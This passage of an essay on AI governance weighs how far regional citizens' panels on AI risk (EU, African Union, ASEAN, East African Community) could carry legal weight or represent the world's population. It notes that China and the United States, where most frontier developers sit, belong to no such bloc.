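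An EU panel's advice can change the law for 450 million people at once, an advantage that the percentages do not capture. A German panel's advice can change German law, and a global panel's cannot change any law. But the EU panel's coverage is much closer to Germany's than to the world's, so it would have authority over a large market but no right to speak for humanity.

### Could other regions copy the EU?

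If every region had a panel, together they would cover many more people than an EU panel alone. The African Union has 55 member states and about 1.5 billion people, or 18 per cent of the world's population. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has 11 members and about 8 per cent. Together with the EU, they account for just under a third of the world's people.

Neither the African Union nor ASEAN has institutions like those that received the European panels' recommendations. The Pan-African Parliament advises the African Union and cannot pass binding laws. The African Union adopted an AI strategy in 2024, but its member states decide whether to carry it out. ASEAN decides by consensus and avoids interfering in its members' affairs. It has no elected parliament or permanent court that could impose a rule on AI companies, and its 2024 guide to AI governance is voluntary.

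The East African Community is a closer match on a smaller scale, with eight member countries and about 4 per cent of the world's population. It has a court and a legislative assembly, whose bills become law if the heads of state agree. Its treaty gives Community law precedence over national law in the fields it covers. But national parliaments choose the assembly's members, governments often pay their contributions late, and the Community has no regulator that could examine a frontier model.

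These regions could still hold advisory panels. Organisers of an African panel would need to choose which of the continent's roughly 2,000 languages to interpret, though a national panel in any large African country would face the same choice. The Global Assembly brought together people from every continent with a fraction of the EU's resources. An African panel could state which risks its members refused to bear, and companies or foreign regulators might listen. It would have trouble keeping a model out, because Africa has no equivalent of the AI Act through which to enforce the panel's view.

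China, India and the United States, which together have about 39 per cent of the world's population, belong to no bloc with EU-style lawmaking, so they would have to take part through national panels. The most important frontier AI companies and laboratories are in China and the United States. A network of regional panels without those two countries would leave out most of the places where developers create the risk, even though it would represent many of the people who bear it.
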